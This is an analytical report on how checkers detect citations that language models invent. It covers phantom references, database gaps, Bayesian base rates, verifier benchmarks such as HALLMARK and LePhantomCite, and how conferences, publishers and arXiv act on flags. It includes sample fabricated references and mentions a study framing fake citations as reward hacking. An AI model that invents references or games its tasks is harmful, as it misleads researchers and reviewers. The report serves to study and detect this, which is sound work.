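According to the editors' summary in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, models also assemble references from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. This makes false hits more likely under matching rules that allow for missing subtitles. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accept a match if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits. An invented title such as "Deep Learning for the History of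 Village Schools" would therefore pass if the 20 records the search returned included the well-known 2015 paper titled "Deep Learning".

Databases can make similar mistakes when they link references to records. Google Scholar credited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with a citation from a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint, which Cabanac had never formally published (Nature, 2026).

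A page that repeats a fabricated reference is harder to guard against, because even an exact search will find it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to locate a nonexistent article. The free version confirmed that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake by finding a social media post from the supposed authors, but its conclusion changed with the prompt.

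The procedure in Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) allows this error. When academic databases had no match for a reference, a language model searched for it with DuckDuckGo. The model could clear references but not flag them, which protects real works. But it could clear a nonexistent work after finding a page that cites it, and the final manual check covered only references for which the model had found nothing.

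### From a sample reference to a thousand citations

People cited nonexistent works long before chatbots. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced one such work to the publisher Elsevier. Kroonenberg, a retired statistician, noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. The reference listed Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton as authors and gave the source as volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*, published in 2000. He couldn't find the article because Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference.

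The sample also appeared in the template for papers in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing concluded that some authors had typed their papers into the template and forgotten to delete the sample. On 24 October 2017, a search of Web of Science found 398 papers citing the phantom. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those were in Procedia. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to make the phantom look like a well-cited article.

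Forgotten template text does not explain every case. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that Web of Science listed as citing the phantom. Eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject, and one did not mention it. She suspected numbered references had made the errors hard to spot and typesetting software might have introduced some of them.

The case received wide press coverage, including Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017), but the citations continued. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, counted more than 500 in Web of Science, including 19 from journal articles published in 2018 and 2019. By 11 November 2020, Google Scholar showed 1,180, according to a blog at Rutgers University (2020). The press coverage also created more pages containing the title, so a check by exact-title search would now accept the phantom reference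 because of articles explaining that it does not exist.

The details in the reference were better clues than its citation count. A journal with 163 volumes would normally be very old, but the closest real title, the *Journal of Science Communication*, started only in 2002, two years after the article's supposed publication.

The origin of a more recent phantom citation is less clear. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It cited "Education governance and datafication" as his article in a 2021 issue of the *European Educational Research Journal*, but he had never written it. A Google search found the same title credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva in a different journal in 2022, and that article did not exist either.

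Tay discusses what is evidently the same nonexistent work, which by then had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some came from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay suspects people may have introduced the error. But he also doubts those dates, because the citing papers were very poor. A paper really published in 2019 could not have cited either of the two versions Williamson describes, which are dated 2021 and 2022.

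### Entries that exist only because of citations

Google Scholar can list a work without having found a copy. When it can't match a reference in a paper's bibliography to a document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. Such an entry has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to the text. Tay thinks several papers may have to cite a work before Google Scholar creates an entry for it.

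Google Scholar's citation entries help with obscure works, because a book that exists only in print may have no other trace there. But the entry for a real book looks the same as one for a book that does not exist. *GhostCite* discusses a supposed 2018 article on detecting hardware Trojans (malicious changes to computer chips). The article appeared only in these entries, and a consistent group of researchers cited it. Its volume and page numbers did not fit the journal, whose archives contained no such article. *GhostCite* classifies the reference as a ghost citation, but suggests that such references may point to internal or restricted papers.

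In their audit of preprints and journal articles, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication. They looked for references that matched no document in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, but whose titles Google Scholar still listed based on citations. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

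The rise is better evidence of fabrication than the level, because some real works have only a citation entry. But the rise doesn't show how far the fabrications have spread, because Zhao and colleagues counted a title even if Google Scholar had only one mention of it. They acknowledge that an invented reference may be indexed only from the paper that first cited it, so part of the rise may be references that nobody has copied.

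Their own check relies on the same kind of evidence. If no document turns up, it still accepts a reference when Google Scholar has a citation entry with at least three citations, or when the quoted title appears in at least three records. The threshold is meant to exclude invented references that appear only in the paper that introduced them, but three papers can contain the same invented title because their authors copied it from one another. The education phantom, with 43 citations, and the Elsevier phantom, with 1,180, would both pass easily, while a real journal article that only one paper cites and no database lists would fail.

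A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, since it would reject many little-cited real works before it rejected a widely cited invented one. Zhao and colleagues also tried a threshold of two and found the same trend, but this doesn't test whether the accepted works exist. The verdicts can also change over time, because an invented reference with one citation today will pass once two more papers copy it.

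Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose lenient criteria because they preferred to underestimate the number of fabrications. That is reasonable for an estimate across millions of references. But a tool that used the same rule to accept individual references as real would be least reliable for the nonexistent works that had spread most widely.

According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create entries for unmatched references, so a record in either is stronger evidence that a work exists than a citation entry in Google Scholar. Web of Science and Scopus let users search unmatched references through features called "Cited Reference Search" and "Secondary documents". A result there shows only that somebody cited the work.

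### Strong and weak hits

A hit is strong evidence if producing it normally requires the work itself, and weak if the reference alone would be enough.

| Hit | Strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | Strong | Its named author may be invented |
| The publisher's record | Strong | It may describe a different work with a similar title |
| A library's copy | Strong | A library search page may build a record from a reference |
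| The journal's table of contents | Strong | It may list a similar title by other authors |
| A bare citation | Weak | The citing author may never have seen the work |
| An aggregator page | Weak | It may repeat details that nobody has checked |
| A generated summary | Weak | The model may have relied on a page that cites a phantom |

Library records can be misleading. Tay describes journal platforms that automatically add a library link to each reference. If the work does not exist, the link still opens what looks like a real catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. A shelf mark, or a librarian who has the book, is much better evidence that the work exists.

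Finding a document proves that it exists, but not that its author does. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on AI-generated papers attributed to nonexistent authors on Zenodo, a public repository where anyone with a free account can create a DOI. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index such papers without verifying them. A reference to one of these papers is not fabricated, even if the paper has little value.

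A table of contents can also be evidence against a reference. When Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science database, had no record of a paper called "Heimdallr", *GhostCite* checked the complete proceedings of the conference named in the reference and confirmed the paper was not there.

A language model's verdict on a reference is only as reliable as the page it relies on. *GhostCite* gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search switched on. On average, the models recognised 15 of the valid references and rejected 23 of the invalid ones, when guessing would have got about 25 of each right. Scores this low suggest a problem with the test, and *GhostCite* cautions that its third-party service may not have activated each developer's full search tools. The models are also old now. But a newer model can still find a page that cites a work that does not exist, so a checker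 should open the link and see what kind of page it is.

### When several hits count as one

*GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that cited a machine learning paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. Google Scholar showed 220 citations to that version. The researchers traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. The button returned the wrong title, and all 16 papers may have copied it from there. AugMix is a real paper, but if they did copy it, their citations are no better evidence for the wrong title than the button alone.

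The reason is easiest to see with two citing papers, A and B. Together they favour the work's existence by the ratio

[P(A cites it | real) / P(A cites it | fabricated)] × [P(B cites it | A does, real) / P(B cites it | A does, fabricated)]

If B's author copied the reference from A without looking for the work, B was equally likely to cite the work whether or not it existed. The second fraction is then 1, so B's citation adds no evidence that the work exists.

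Suppose a citation in another paper is 12 times as likely for a real work as for a fabricated one. Three independent citations would multiply the odds that the work is real by 12³, or 1,728. If two of the three authors copied the citation from the other, the odds would increase only by a factor of 12.

Copying appears to be common. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of citing authors read the original paper. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, describes a misprinted citation that other authors repeated 78 times. They are unlikely to have made the same misprint independently.

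Papers can get a citation from the same source even if their authors never read one another's work. If models combine names and keywords in predictable ways, two people who ask a chatbot about the same subject may receive the same nonexistent work. Citations may also come from a paid service. Richardson (2025) examined the Google Scholar profile of an apparent client of one such service and found that many of the citing papers had entered Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an online index for philosophy. One of the cited articles was about remote heart rate monitoring.

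A checker can look for signs that citations share a source, such as the same misprint, the same wrong page numbers or overlapping authors. A citing paper is more useful if it quotes a passage or reports a detail that the title doesn't reveal, because its author may have had a copy of the work. But a language model could have invented the passage or detail along with the reference, so it is mainly a reason to ask the citing author for the work.

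## What checkers conclude when nothing is found

An empty search result does not by itself give the probability that a reference is fabricated. That probability also depends on how often the search misses real works of the same kind, and on the *base rate*, the share of the checked references that are in fact fabricated. Bayes' rule combines them. Let b be the base rate. As before, r is the probability that the search confirms a real work, and f is the probability that a fabricated reference gets a false hit. Then

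P(fabricated | empty) = b(1 − f) / [b(1 − f) + (1 − b)(1 − r)]

Suppose that 20% of the references are fabricated and that a fabricated one returns nothing 99% of the time. If the search misses 2% of real works, the probability that an empty result means fabrication is

(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.198 / 0.214 ≈ 0.925

or 92.5%. If the search misses half of the real works, the probability is

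0.198 / (0.198 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.198 / 0.598 ≈ 0.33

or 33%, so two out of three references that return nothing are real.

The base rate matters just as much:

| Share of references fabricated | Search misses 2% of real works | Misses 10% | Misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 66% |
| 20% | 93% | 71% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% | 17% | 4% |

A 50% base rate of fabrication is close to what Agrawal and colleagues measured for GPT-4's titles in 2023. A rate of 2% would be high for a bibliography that a person compiled. A checker who learned to trust empty results on chatbot output will therefore be wrong much more often on ordinary papers, even with the same search engine. Most lists also mix different kinds of work, so the checker needs one column of the table when a search for a conference paper finds nothing and another when a search for a thesis does.

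### Court cases missing from a free database

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested what verifiers do when a lookup finds nothing. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short legal texts, including 1,000 excerpts from American appellate briefs. They altered some citations and asked language models to find the errors.

The study used briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 so that chatbots were unlikely to have written any of them. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs, 2,854 (10%) returned nothing in CourtListener, the free collection of court decisions. Most of these used an identifier from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. The base rate of fabrication was close to zero, so hardly any of the empty lookups can have meant that a case was invented. Even if 2% of the citations in a new brief were fabricated, a citation that returned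 nothing would have only a 17% probability of being one of them.

Liu and colleagues did not alter the citations that CourtListener could not find. The test set contains 132 of them, all correct, so flagging any of them is a false negative.

| Verifier | Correct citations flagged, of 132 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 46.2% |
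| GPT-OSS 120B | 54 | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 14 | 10.6% |

All six could search both the web and CourtListener, but some searched the web more than others. Among the first five, which ran in the same software, web searches made up 8.3% of GPT-5's actions, 3.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 1.7% of Qwen3.6-27B's. The models that searched the web more tended to flag fewer of the correct citations, though five models are too few to prove that searching was the cause.

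Extra searching helped GPT-5 check one citation, "2006 WL 644442", a Westlaw number with no match in CourtListener. GPT-5 searched the web for the case name and docket number and found a federal court document that cited the same decision. It later found nothing on Google Scholar but kept its verdict that the citation was correct, noting that Google Scholar might well lack an unpublished order available only on Westlaw. A citation in another court document is usually weak evidence, but this one came from a lawsuit opened in 2014, long before lawyers had chatbots.

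In another brief, the citation gave only the pages "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". A lookup for page 608 returned nothing, apparently because CourtListener lists a case by its first page. GPT-5 tried page 599 and found the case.

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left another 33 undecided. It never checked some of the rest, typically because their format was unusual. Claude Code instead looked for the text of the cited decision, since CourtListener may hold a case without its Westlaw number. This does not check the number itself, so a real case cited with an invented number could pass.

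Even with its extra searching, GPT-5 caught all the nonexistent cases in the test set, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, Liu and colleagues had made these cases easy to catch by placing them in nonexistent series of court reports. An invented case in a real series would be a harder test.

### How many flags are right

*HALLMARK* tests verifiers on 2,526 BibTeX entries for academic references. The bad entries have 14 types of error, ranging from a DOI that leads nowhere to an entirely invented paper, so some of them cite real works with wrong details. The results below come from the largest public part of *HALLMARK*, which has 513 valid entries and 606 bad ones.

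The benchmark's "detection rate" is the share of bad entries that a verifier flags. Its "false positive rate" is the share of valid entries flagged, which this report calls the false-negative rate. That rate ranged from 4.3% to 70.2% across the 13 verifiers in the main comparison. One verifier only tested whether an entry's DOI worked, and the other 12 were language models judging from memory, without search. A model that cannot recall a real paper may treat it as invented, much as a search-based checker may when the paper is missing from its index.

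Reviewers have to check every flag, so they also need to know the *precision of flags*, the share of flagged items that are in fact fabricated (or, in this benchmark, bad). More than half of the benchmark's entries are bad, which makes precision look much better than it would be on a normal bibliography. *HALLMARK* therefore recalculates it for a base rate of 2%:

| Verifier | Bad entries caught | Valid entries wrongly flagged | Precision of flags at 2% |
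|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

If 2% of the references in a list of 1,000 are bad, the list has 20 bad entries and 980 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 9.5 of the bad entries on average and wrongly flag 49 valid ones, so its precision would be about 16% (9.5/58.5). DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch 18 bad entries but wrongly flag 688 valid ones, for a precision under 3% (18/706). That is only slightly better than picking references at random, since 2% of those would be bad.

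The DOI check had the lowest rate of wrongful flags, but it missed so many bad entries that its precision was lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Precision depends on the ratio between the two rates:

odds that a flag is right = (share of bad entries caught / share of valid entries flagged) × b / (1 − b)

The base rate therefore greatly affects how high the best precision is, but not which verifier has it. Even 2% may be too high, since İlter found fabrications in only 0.14% of the references in survey papers. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be about 1.3%. The comparison is rough, because İlter did not count real works cited with wrong details.

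The error rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt alone changed a model's rate of wrongful flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. With the same prompt and settings, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of valid entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, so the service behind the model's name had evidently changed.

### One missing record

A verifier can wrongly flag many valid entries even when it can use a database to look up papers it doesn't remember. *HALLMARK* tested three agents, language models that could make up to five lookups for each entry. They caught 97% to 99% of the bad entries but wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory in the same round of tests, wrongly flagged only 12.7%.

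*HALLMARK*'s explanation is that the agents tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match. To test this without a language model, its developers looked up every title in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and compared rules for turning the results into a verdict. The published error rates for these rules make it possible to work out how many of the three databases lacked each entry:

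| Databases with no matching title | Share of bad entries | Share of valid entries | Ratio of bad to valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 27.1% | 0.6 |
| Exactly one | 41.8% | 52.8% | 0.8 |
| Exactly two | 16.6% | 15.2% | 1.1 |
| All three | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |

More than half of the benchmark's valid entries were missing from exactly one database, though hardly any were obscure. Only 46% of the valid entries came with a DOI, which Crossref requires.

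Absence from exactly one database was more common among valid entries than among bad ones, so it was no reason to suspect an entry. Absence from two was almost equally common in both groups. Only absence from all three was evidence of a bad entry, and it was only five times as common among bad entries as among valid ones. The ratio would be higher for invented works alone, because the bad entries include real papers whose titles a database can still match.

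Of the three agents, this explanation best fits the one that queried the databases itself. The other two used bibtex-updater, a program from *HALLMARK*'s developers that checks entries against several databases. They may have reacted to partial matches in its reports as well as to missing records. GPT-5.1 with this program wrongly flagged 47.0% of the valid entries in the main test but only 4.5% of the valid ones in a separate set of journal articles that ChatGPT had cited. Databases cover such articles well, so the program could usually confirm them outright.

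A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. Semantic Scholar rejected the developers' requests during their tests, and they point out that a verifier that treats such a failure as "no record found" will flag real papers whenever a database is unavailable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the same kind of error in a language model that judged citations by searching the web. When its search deteriorated during the study, the model called real works fabricated because it could not confirm them. Naboulsi noticed the problem during data collection and treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

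### Rules for reaching a verdict

A better rule can reduce wrongful flags even when the databases stay the same. The first three rows below are for different rules applied to the same lookups in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, and the last row is for bibtex-updater. The precision column again assumes a base rate of 2%.

| When the verifier flags an entry | Bad entries caught | Valid entries wrongly flagged | Precision of flags |
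|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| At least two of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Every database lacks it, or a record contradicts its details | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |

Flagging an entry only when it was missing from every place searched cut wrongful flags to a fifteenth of the number under the strictest rule, but caught only a quarter of the bad entries. Many of the rest cited a real title with the wrong authors or venue, which a search for the title alone cannot reveal. Comparing each entry's details with a bibliographic record catches most of these without adding many wrongful flags.

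A checker could also flag an entry only when a record contradicts its details. This rule would never flag a real work that the databases lack, because they would hold no record to contradict it, but it would miss most invented works for the same reason. *HALLMARK* classified 40 of 72 fabricated citations from documented incidents as entirely invented, so the rule could miss more than half of such fabrications unless the checker also looked for other evidence, such as the contents of the cited journal issue.

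Tong and colleagues show that search can help a great deal if the verifier handles missing evidence carefully. Their program, CiteAnchor, compares each field with the records it finds and notes whether they agree, conflict or leave the field out. It searches the general web only if the databases offer no plausible match. They tested it with the model GPT-5.6 Luna on the 2,889 correct and 467 bad references that *CiteAudit* had collected from real papers:

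| Method, all with GPT-5.6 Luna | Bad references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no search | 120 (26%) | 54 (1.9%) |
| *CiteAudit*'s procedure | 361 (77%) | 120 (4.2%) |
| CiteAnchor | 378 (81%) | 54 (1.9%) |

CiteAnchor caught three times as many bad references as the model did from memory, with no increase in wrongful flags. Lookups had the opposite effect on the agents built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Much of the difference probably comes from how the verifier uses the evidence. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same search results but asked for a single overall judgement, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad references caught, fell from 84.1 to 64.3.

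*CiteAudit* is stricter when evidence is missing. It instructs a language model to judge whether the cited paper exists using only the search results, and to answer "false" unless they meet the conditions for a match. A mention in an unrelated paper's bibliography doesn't count. This rule excludes fake references that have been copied from one paper to another, but also real reports that appear online only in such bibliographies.

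### Leaving a reference unresolved

A verifier can avoid guessing by returning an unresolved verdict. In the main *HALLMARK* test, bibtex-updater did this for 154 of the 1,119 entries, mostly because it had found no record good enough to compare. Its error rates depend heavily on how one counts these entries:

| Treatment of unresolved entries | Bad entries caught | Valid entries wrongly flagged |
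|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Count them as valid | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Count them as flags | 98.7% | 14.0% |

The first row alone makes the program look nearly perfect. Leaving out unresolved entries lets a verifier improve its score by not judging hard cases, so anyone who publishes an error rate should also report the share of items left unresolved.

These rates also imply that the program left about 10% of the valid entries and 17% of the bad ones unresolved. If 2% of the references in a list of 1,000 were bad, the unresolved entries would include about 94 valid ones and three or four bad ones. A reviewer who treated every unresolved entry as fabricated would be wrong about 96% of the time.

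Human checkers also sometimes have to leave open whether a source exists. Liu and colleagues could not find some cases from the original briefs, even on Westlaw, but were not confident that the cases didn't exist. When scoring the verifiers, they counted flagging one of these cases as correct but did not penalise a verifier for not flagging it.

But too much caution discards correct answers. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a program that replaces a verdict on a factual claim with "not enough information" if the evidence fails certain checks. In one comparison, the program replaced 24 verdicts, which made ten correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct. The other nine were wrong both before and after. The checks did more harm than good on real-world claims, which often require the reader to infer something that no passage states outright.

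### Papers newer than the training data

A model that judges references from memory has no record of anything published after its training data ends. *HALLMARK* compared the models' wrongful flags on its main set, mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, with those on 300 valid papers from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Main set | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
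| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (May 2026) | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and it flagged 99.3% of the valid papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, flagged 56.8% of them. It also flagged 28.0% of the valid papers from 2024, which its data should have covered, so newer training data only partly solves the problem.

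The two Claude models may have done well because they had seen these papers in training, or because they were less inclined to treat an unfamiliar title as false. *HALLMARK* tested this by giving models the titles of 150 recent papers and asking who wrote them. Opus 4.7 recalled only 29% of the papers but accepted 84% of the rest. GPT-5.1 recalled none and accepted 8%. Memory doesn't seem to be the main explanation, at least for Opus 4.7, though a model may have seen a paper without being able to name its authors.

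The developers also tried adding a reminder that the model's training data had a cutoff and an instruction to answer "uncertain" if it could not confidently recall a paper. GPT-5.1 no longer wrongly flagged any recent paper, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Qwen3-235B did so for nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer less often, for 49% of the recent entries and 9% of the older ones, and its wrongful flags fell by about half among the entries it still judged. Gemini 2.5 Flash still wrongly flagged 47% of the recent papers that it judged.

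Newer models have replaced all of these, but they have cutoffs too. Searching doesn't fully solve the problem, because scholarly databases also lag behind on new papers.

### Checking in stages

Many verifiers look in a scholarly database first and use a slower method only for the references that fail. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) checked about 108,000 references this way, all generated by nine models on computer science topics. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, by DOI if the reference had one and otherwise by title, and labelled it "supported", "partial" or "unsupported". For every partial or unsupported reference, GPT-5.4-mini then searched the web and compared what it found with the OpenAlex result. The program changed the label only if the web evidence clearly supported a different one.

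The second search can find real papers that OpenAlex lacks, along with preprints that OpenAlex lists only in their published form. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the procedure reliably separates real hallucinations from gaps in the database. But we can't tell from the 93% how many of the roughly 14 wrong labels were on real works. The procedure has no "unresolved" verdict, so a reference remains "unsupported" if the web search finds nothing.

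*HALLMARK*'s two-stage cascade starts with bibtex-updater, which settled 882 of the 1,119 entries. The other 237 went to a language model that could make up to five lookups for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and entries still unresolved counted as flagged, the cascade caught 99.0% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. If 2% of entries were bad, about 35% of its flags would be right, more than twice the share for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a second set of entries, the cascade wrongly flagged 5.8% of the valid ones, which would lower its share of correct flags to about 26%.

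These figures are probably too optimistic because the developers built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and its checks partly match the benchmark's error types. *HALLMARK* therefore treats the results as an upper bound and leaves the cascade out of its rankings.

The language model also contributed very little to this result. Of the 237 entries it received, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 151, accepted 2 and left 84 unresolved. Since unresolved entries counted as flags, flagging all 237 automatically would have changed only two verdicts. The published rates imply that at most 21 of the 237 were valid, so flagging nearly all of them worked well. In an ordinary bibliography, where bad entries are rare, valid works could easily make up most of what reaches the second stage. The model would then have to recognise them as real, an ability this test barely measured.

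## How conferences, publishers and archives act on flags

A wrong flag slightly inflates a researcher's count of references invented by models, but it can also lead a conference to reject an author's paper. Most organisations that screen references therefore ask people to confirm the flags, but their standards of proof and penalties differ.

### ICLR: three people for each flagged paper

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. Software extracted their references and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a standard web search. The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, wrote afterwards that this system had a "significant false positive rate", meaning it flagged many acceptable references. They gave the example of a work whose non-English title the submission's authors had translated into English.

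The chairs used the flags only to decide what people should check. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. If they confirmed a hallucinated reference, the chairs desk-rejected the paper, turning it down without judging its merits. Authors could appeal if their papers had been flagged by mistake.

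Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. The ICLR chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but declined to say how many they had rejected. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions in total, so at least about 220 of the flagged manuscripts were not desk-rejected. Their references may have passed the manual checks, or their authors may have withdrawn the manuscripts first.

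GPTZero checked 300 ICLR submissions in December 2025 and flagged 90 as citing something that appeared not to exist online. After human verification, it confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50 of them. Rejecting all 90 would have meant rejecting 40 papers with no confirmed hallucinated citation.

GPTZero wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine citations in the *CiteAudit* test, as The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported. It must have been much less strict at ICLR, where it flagged only 1.3% of all citations. The version or settings may have been different.

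### ACL and EMNLP: rejection after acceptance, and bans

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) acted later in the process, when authors had more to lose. During final checks of papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the references did not exist. ACL rejected the papers, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. It later added that affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could not correct a reference and keep their place. In its statement, ACL mentioned no appeal channel and did not say how many flagged papers the committee cleared.

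EMNLP, another large conference in the same field, may also desk-reject submissions with hallucinated citations and bar all their authors from EMNLP 2026 and 2027, according to its *Call for Main Conference Papers*. GPTZero screens every bibliography entry, and committee members then examine the flags. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells writing software, reports that 258 papers were rejected over references.

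EMNLP's call refers to "hallucinated citations", but GPTZero's announcement of the partnership says that papers with "any unverifiable reference" may be desk-rejected. That wording could cover a real thesis that exists only on paper, since a committee member with a web browser may be unable to verify it. The 2027 policy of EACL, the association's European conference, uses the heading "Unverifiable References" and describes GPTZero as detecting references that do not exist "in academic databases". If committee members took that wording literally, they could reject a paper for citing a real work that no database lists.

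Rejecting a paper for a single reference also makes small error rates add up. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1% of real references, independently of one another. The chance that an honest paper with n references receives at least one flag is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 33% for 40 references, about the average for a computational linguistics paper, and 63% for 100. If committee members then upheld one wrong flag in 50, about 0.8% of honest papers with 40 references would still face rejection. That would be 80 papers in every 10,000.

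### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, penalises the author instead of the paper alone. 404 Media reported the policy in May 2026, after Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

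Dietterich's examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. A leftover remark such as "would you like me to make any changes?" is hard to explain any other way. A reference that can't be found in a search is much weaker evidence, and shouldn't meet this standard unless something else shows that the work does not exist.

According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the moderators' findings before an arXiv ban takes effect, and Dietterich told Nature that moderators would consider appeals. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat softer penalty to CERN Courier (2026), in which suspended authors can request reinstatement after the year and only some of them must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times.

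arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their consent. It would not suspend a collaboration of thousands over one member's submission. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

### Publishers can ask the author first

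Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, told Naddaf and Quill that its screening tool finds potential reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. The tool also flags references to irrelevant or retracted work, so the 5% figure is not a fabrication rate. Frontiers added that "not all flagged references ultimately turn out to be genuinely problematic", but did not say how many do.

Other publishers described how they respond when they find a problem. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the errors neither affect its conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues, while Springer Nature withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references. Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a Taylor & Francis journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January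 2026 over fake references and does not let the authors resubmit.

Publishers can still correct or retract work after publication. The dental paper that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint now cites the preprint correctly. Tay mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Gaps in the databases probably don't explain so many failures in such a well-indexed field. Even if the publisher's checks missed 10% of real works, a list of 46 real references would produce only about five failures.

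### How two audits confirm a flag

*HalluCitation Matters* and *Phantom References* set different rules for deciding that a reference is hallucinated. *HalluCitation Matters* extracted about 742,000 citations from 17,842 computational linguistics papers, selected those that seemed to cite arXiv or a conference run by ACL, and searched for their titles in four databases. If no title in the databases was at least 90% similar, the citation became a candidate for checking by hand. There were 4,104 candidates, in 2,950 papers.

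A candidate counted as hallucinated if the researchers could find no corresponding paper. It also counted if two or more of its details (title, author list, venue or page range) differed from those of the closest paper they found and no reliable source supported the differing details. They stopped checking a paper after confirming one hallucinated citation. They confirmed a hallucinated citation in 295 papers, 10% of those with a candidate.

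| Candidates in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

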